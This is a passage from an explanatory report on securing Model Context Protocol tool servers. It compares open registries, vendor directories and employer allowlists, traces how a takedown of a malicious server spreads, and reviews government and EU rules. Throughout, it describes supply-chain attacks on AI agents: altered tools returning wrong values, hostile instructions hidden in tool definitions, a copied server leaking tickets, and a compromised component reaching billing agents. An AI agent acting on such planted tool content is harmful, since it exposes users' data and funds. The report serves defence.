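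Testing a tool's behaviour can catch some of these changes. Chen and colleagues record a trusted server's responses to a set of test requests and later repeat the requests. Over eleven weeks, seven of their 59 tools changed their responses even though the server versions were pinned, but none of the changes was evidence of an attack. Three of the tools were affected by the reinstallation, three were weather tools with legitimately updated content, and one recommended Amazon documentation.

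A separate test replaced some of an agent's tools with altered copies that kept the original descriptions. The agent received wrong values in 15 of 16 tasks without the behaviour check and in nine with it. The remaining errors came from two tools whose test requests never triggered the altered behaviour. The agent's measured success rate, the usual score, was 100% with and without the check, so it did not reflect the wrong values.

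This method suits tools that only read data and give predictable answers. The test requests actually run the tool, so the company would need a test account for any tool that sends messages or pays refunds. A full check took up to 512 calls per tool. The method also checks only what the tool returns, so it would have missed the extra recipient that `postmark-mcp` added.

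## Who should check tool registries, and how

The administrator now has a routine for checking the nightly agent's three servers and noticing when they change. Other companies repeat the same work on many of the same servers, and companies without such an administrator probably skip it. Somebody could instead check each server once for everyone. The official registry, vendors that run their own directories, employers and governments could each do part of this work.

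### Who decides now

The Agentic AI Foundation has housed MCP since December 2025 but does not run the registry. Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, counts 146 members. A governing board, which Nalley chairs, sets the foundation's strategy. A technical committee decides which new projects may join, and each of the eight top-tier ("platinum") members appoints one person to it. Working groups on subjects such as security and regulation send proposals to both bodies. Nalley does not say that any of these groups is responsible for reviewing tool servers.

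MCP's maintainers make the technical decisions. Under the Model Context Protocol governance rules, two Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, have the final say and can veto any decision. Below them, seven Core Maintainers steer the specification and can overrule other maintainers by majority vote. Seats belong to individuals, so no company has a reserved place, but most maintainers presumably have employers with an interest in the outcome. For example, Clare Liguori of Amazon Web Services became a Core Maintainer in April (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

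A small working group runs the official Model Context Protocol registry. Its charter listed four active members in April 2026. The group's leads are Tadas Antanavicius of PulseMCP, which runs its own directory, and Radoslav Dimitrov of Stacklok, which makes ToolHive. They know the problem well, but their employers could benefit if the official registry leaves curation to others. The group can set its own priorities but needs the Core Maintainers' approval to expand its scope, so it would probably have to ask them before it started reviewing servers' code.

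The group also has little capacity for such work. The charter listed automated uptime monitoring and issue triage as plans for the second quarter of 2026, but nobody had yet taken charge of either.

### The case for an open registry

Reviewing every new server would take far more people than the working group has. The number of active servers in the official registry grew by about 174 a day between late April and late July 2026. Suppose a review takes a hypothetical four hours:

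174 × 4 = 696 hours a day

That is full-time work for 87 people, seven days a week, and it leaves no time to recheck servers that change. A faster automated review would miss much of what a four-hour review is meant to catch. If the registry kept the thorough review and hired fewer people, a developer with a useful server might wait months for a listing.

Openness also lets outsiders check the registry. Anyone can download its records without an account, which made the studies of silent changes possible. A vendor's directory may show outsiders only the servers the vendor accepted, with no record of those it rejected or removed.

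The registry's founders also wanted to allow different standards. Model Context Protocol's *Introducing the MCP Registry* describes a shared source of data from which marketplaces and companies choose their own servers. A hospital and a game studio can then apply different rules to the same server, and no single company can keep a competitor's server out of every catalogue.

All of this depends on someone downstream of the registry doing the checking. A user who installs a server straight from the official registry gets a verified name and almost no other protection.

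### The case for a gatekeeper

If 1,000 companies each spend four hours reviewing the same server, they spend 4,000 hours on work that one competent reviewer could do in four. Many users can't review code. A vendor with its own directory has the money to hire reviewers and a reason to do so, because a malicious server would damage the vendor's product.

Claude's directory listed over 950 servers in July 2026, about one for every 20 in the official registry. A directory that size is small enough to recheck. If server descriptions changed at the rate Gautam Bharti measured in the official registry, 950 servers would have about two changes a day, although tool definitions probably change more often.

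A vendor that also makes the host can see problems across many customers. Anthropic gives developers a dashboard of errors and delays for the servers they have published in its directory, and the same data could reveal a server that suddenly behaves differently. The vendor could also make its host refuse to connect to a bad server, which would protect people who had already added it. The official registry can't block these connections because it isn't involved when a host calls a server.

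The drawback is dependence on one company's choices. A vendor may reject a server because it competes with the vendor's own product, and a developer may have to go through a separate review for each host. A vendor can also end the service. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud API Registry release notes* (2026), Google shut down the registry's functions for listing, enabling and disabling MCP servers on 30 July. The servers stayed available to customers who had enabled the underlying service, but anyone who had used the registry to enable or disable them needed another way to do it.

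*Same Name, Different Server* cites a 2019 study which found that a small set of maintainers accounted for much of the risk in npm, an older package registry. A gatekeeper with few reviewers could therefore start with the most widely used servers and the accounts that control them, though it might never reach smaller servers such as `postmark-mcp`.

### Private registries and employer allowlists

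An employer knows what data its agents handle, which no public reviewer can know. The currency converter may be fine for an agent that plans travel but not for one that reads customer records. A private subregistry lets the employer record which tools are acceptable for which agents.

The NSA recommends that companies enroll their tool servers in a registry for internal use, and names the MCP Registry service as one option. But the official registry accepts only public servers, and the working group's charter rules out committing to an "enterprise-ready" version that companies could run themselves. A company can build its own registry to the published API specification or buy one from a supplier such as JFrog, which announced its product's general release in *From Agentic Risk to Agentic Confidence*.

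Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* explains how a subregistry can add its own information to a copied record, under a key that identifies the subregistry. The company's entry for the help-desk server might include this hypothetical addition:

```json
"_meta": {
  "org.example.registry/approval": {
    "approvedBy": "security-team",
    "reviewed": "2026-12-03",
    "reviewAgainBy": "2027-03-03",
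    "agents": ["support-night-agent"],
    "toolListHash": "sha256:41be07..."
  }
}
```

The entry names the agent because approval for one agent shouldn't automatically cover another. It also names a team responsible for the decision, which no public registry provides.

If employees can add any server to a configuration file, a private registry protects only the people who choose to use it. To enforce the registry, the host or gateway has to refuse every server that isn't on it. Employees will then have to wait for approvals, and if the wait is long, some will look for ways around the rule. A company with no security staff will get little from an allowlist that nobody has time to maintain, and would do better to choose servers from a directory that a vendor reviews.

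### Duties that registries could take on

Some protections would help every user if the official registry provided them. *Same Name, Different Server* proposes that the registry store each version's tool definitions, publish machine-readable comparisons between versions, and treat a move to a different host as a breaking change that requires new consent. Older package registries added immutable versions, signed provenance and notices of withdrawn releases after attackers repeatedly exploited trusted names to deliver new content.

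**Signed provenance** links a package to its source code. The system that builds the package signs a statement naming the repository and exact code version it used, and a client checks the signature before installation. For the help-desk server, this would show that the code the administrator reviewed is the code that runs. It would not show that the code is safe, because a dishonest developer can sign a harmful package. It is also little help with remote servers, because the client has no package to check.

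If the registry stored tool definitions, outsiders could search all of them for hostile instructions. Publishers can already attach up to 4 KB of their own data to a record, according to Model Context Protocol. That is too little for the full definitions of a large server but enough for the names and fingerprints of about 40 tools. But the registry doesn't check this data, and an attacker would publish fingerprints that match the hostile definitions. It would be better for the registry to connect to each server and save the definitions it receives. A malicious operator could still send harmless definitions to the registry and different ones to victims, but a host that compared the definitions it received with the registry's copy would notice the difference.

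**Scan results** are simple to publish, but users can easily misread them. The example in the Model Context Protocol guidance for subregistries has a scan date and a vulnerability count of zero. Because scanners' error rates differ so much, a useful result would also name the scanner, its version and the exact package it examined. Without those details, a user may take "0" to mean that the server is safe.

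**Notices of changed hosts** would cost users very little attention. The census found 441 moves to a different host in about eleven months, compared with 16,627 changes of all kinds:

441 / 335 days ≈ 1.3 a day

16,627 / 335 days ≈ 50 a day

These rates cover the whole registry, so a company with a few servers would rarely see a notice about a move. A host could reasonably stop and ask for consent at each move. It should not ask for every new version, since one server in the census had published 1,159.

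No registry can catch every attack. Rostamzadeh and colleagues sort 49 attacks by the earliest point where someone could stop them, and assign lookalike names and malicious listings to the registry. But a registry can check only the fixed information available at submission, so if a server turns harmful later, the host may be the first place where anyone can observe the change. Registry duties would also not affect servers that spread by other routes, as `productivity-suite` did.

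### How a takedown travels

Suppose someone copies the help-desk server, adds code that sends tickets to an outsider, and publishes the copy on npm and in the official registry. Several companies install it before a researcher notices. The takedown would then go through these steps:

1. The researcher reports the package to npm and opens an issue on the official registry's GitHub page, as the Model Context Protocol FAQ advises.
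2. npm removes the package. New installations fail, but existing copies keep working.
3. A registry maintainer marks the entry as deleted, which hides it from ordinary listings.
4. Subregistries pick up the new status the next time they fetch changes, typically about an hour later. Each one decides whether to remove the entry.
5. Hosts that saved a subregistry's list may show the entry until they refresh it.
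6. Each company that installed the server has to find out, remove it and replace every credential it could read.

None of the first five steps triggers the last one. If npm and the registry both act at 8 p.m. and every subregistry follows by 9 p.m., an agent with an installed copy will still start it at 2 a.m. The official registry can't warn the affected companies directly, because they downloaded the package from npm.

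Remote servers are harder to remove because there is no package for npm to delete. A server's address still works after its registry entry is marked as deleted, and only the operator, the hosting company or the domain provider can take it offline. Customers have to block the address themselves and revoke the tokens they gave the server.

In the GitHub discussion *Data replication model, and fast takedown of nasty servers*, an engineer who worked on the package registry NuGet told the maintainers that a central registry that works mainly through copies shares responsibility for removals with everyone who copies it, and that one slow subregistry can keep a malicious server available. A maintainer replied that removing malicious code falls mainly to npm, PyPI and the other services that host it, but called this thinking "perhaps naive" and said the project had no long-term staffing for operations.

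Subregistries can now request recent deletions, but the "deleted" status has become ambiguous. According to the Model Context Protocol guidance, it typically means the server broke the moderation policy, but publishers can now also use it to retire a harmless product. A subregistry can't tell malware from an unsupported old version by the status alone. A participant in the GitHub discussion suggested marking malicious entries as such, which would let hosts treat them as emergencies. The registry would also have to prevent publishers from reversing the maintainers' decision.

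Meanwhile, a company can close part of the gap itself. Before each run, the host can request the registry's record for every approved version and refuse to start a server whose status is "deleted". The registry doesn't guarantee that it will be available, so the administrator has to decide what happens when the host gets no answer. The working group's charter sets a target of 99.9% uptime. If the registry meets it and the host cancels the run whenever the check fails, the expected number of lost runs is small:

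365 × 0.001 ≈ 0.4 a year

That is one missed summary every two or three years, and retrying a few minutes later would prevent some of these misses. The check is still worth having, although it works only after a maintainer has marked the entry.

Fast takedowns also carry a risk. If many hosts automatically disabled any server the registry took down, one maintainer who believed a false report could stop thousands of agents overnight. Under the Model Context Protocol moderation policy, a publisher can appeal by opening an issue on GitHub, but the policy sets no deadline for an answer. A sensible rule would let one maintainer suspend a server immediately and require a second to confirm the decision within a day.

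### What governments recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the NSA announced on 30 April 2026 (NSA, 2026). They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data. On a strict reading, this rules out the nightly agent, which reads customers' addresses and orders. The agencies also suggest looking at other solutions for repetitive work, which supports replacing most of the agent with a fixed program.

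One recommendation for outside tools is to keep a trusted registry of third-party components, allow only approved tools and versions, and verify them regularly. Another is to write tool descriptions in a standard format without persuasive language, because agents choose persuasively described tools more often. The people who design or operate the system, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

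One of the agencies' scenarios closely resembles the nightly agent. An organisation uses an agent to sort support tickets and connects a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing its access. An attacker takes over the component. Because the system checks permissions only at start-up, the attacker can use sensitive account functions, and then reaches other agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permissions at each call would have limited the damage, as would stronger separation between the agents.

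The NSA's guide to MCP followed in May. It gives advice on sandboxes, network limits and logs, and recommends keeping an inventory of every deployed server with its version, patch history and known problems. It also urges caution about letting agents discover tools while they run, unless something verifies where the tools come from or whether the agent may use them. Some of the guide's technical detail is already out of date. For example, it discusses the risks of session IDs, which MCP dropped in July.

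Neither document creates a legal duty for an ordinary company. The NSA wrote its guide mainly for US national security systems, the Department of War and defence contractors, and offers it "as is". The joint paper describes itself as general material and disclaims liability for any loss. A government customer could still write either one into a contract.

Both documents also make the organisation that uses the agent responsible for the checks. Any registry they recommend is an internal list of approved components, and neither sets rules for public registries. This is sound advice for a bank or a ministry, but it leaves small companies dependent on whatever checks the public registries make.

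### Industry standards and EU law

Industry groups have produced checklists for reviewers. ASD's ACSC and its partners list OWASP's 2026 top ten risks for agentic applications among their resources, but warn that OWASP's earlier list for language models may miss attacks specific to agents. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group within the standards body OASIS, has published a paper on MCP security. The NSA cites the paper's concerns about permissions, trust boundaries and the misuse of agents. A vendor that follows these documents may well have a safer server, but following them is not a certification.

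In February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, started an initiative on standards for AI agents, including their security and identity. NIST's standards are generally voluntary for private companies, so they would bind a registry only if a law or contract required them.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, and must also inform affected users. Whether these duties apply to a tool server depends mostly on who supplies it and how:

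| Who | Do the reporting duties apply? |
|---|---|
| A company that sells a help-desk product with a local tool server | probably, as the manufacturer |
| A volunteer who publishes a free server with no commercial purpose | no |
| The operator of a remote server | if the server is part of a product that needs it to work; a standalone online service generally falls under other rules |
| The official registry | probably not, because the Act does not treat hosting software in an open repository as supplying it commercially, and the registry holds only metadata |
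| A foundation that supports open-source software for commercial use | possibly, with lighter duties |

The Act would do little about a developer who sets out to steal, since they won't report their own theft. It is more useful when an attacker takes over an honest vendor's publishing account and adds malicious code to its server. The vendor would then probably have to tell the authorities and its customers, including those with installed copies. This would provide the warning that the takedown process lacks, at least for commercial servers. But the Act doesn't require the vendor to update the server's registry entry, so a subregistry could go on listing the bad version. The Act's main security requirements for products apply from December 2027.

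### Dividing the work

The options compare as follows:

| Option | Harm it can stop | Who pays | How quickly a bad server disappears | Who is answerable | Openness lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open central registry | publishing under somebody else's verified name; malware that someone reports | contributors and their employers | from listings, once a maintainer acts; installed copies remain | nobody, for a server's safety | almost none |
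| Directory reviewed by a vendor | known flaws and obvious malware | the vendor | possibly at once, if the vendor also controls the host | the vendor, as far as its terms allow | one company decides what to list |
| Private subregistry with an enforced allowlist | use of unapproved servers | the employer | at once within the company, if a gateway or host enforces the list | a named team | employees must wait for approval |
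| Technical duties on registries | mismatched packages; unnoticed moves and rewritten definitions | the registry and, through extra work, publishers | faster, if hosts act on the notices | the registry, for accurate records | little, though small publishers have more to do |
| Public rules | slow or secret handling of exploited flaws | manufacturers and taxpayers | depends on the manufacturer | the manufacturer, by law | volunteers may stop publishing if the rules reach them |

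For an unattended agent, the employer's allowlist matters most, because it is the only option that accounts for the agent's data and can block a server at night. The employer can set one up without waiting for anyone else. Vendors' reviews can reduce the work, but even if a server is listed in Claude's directory, the employer still has to decide whether the nightly agent should have access to the refund system.

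The official registry should stay open to new publishers, but users should also be able to see what has changed. The registry could store tool definitions, post notices when hosts move, and give malware a separate status without excluding anyone from publishing.

The registry also needs people who can act on a report at any hour. Covering all 168 hours of a week takes at least five people on 40-hour contracts, compared with 87 for a full review of new servers. The Agentic AI Foundation has 146 members, so it could probably pay for a rota of five. That would help agents that run at night more than a slow review of every listing.
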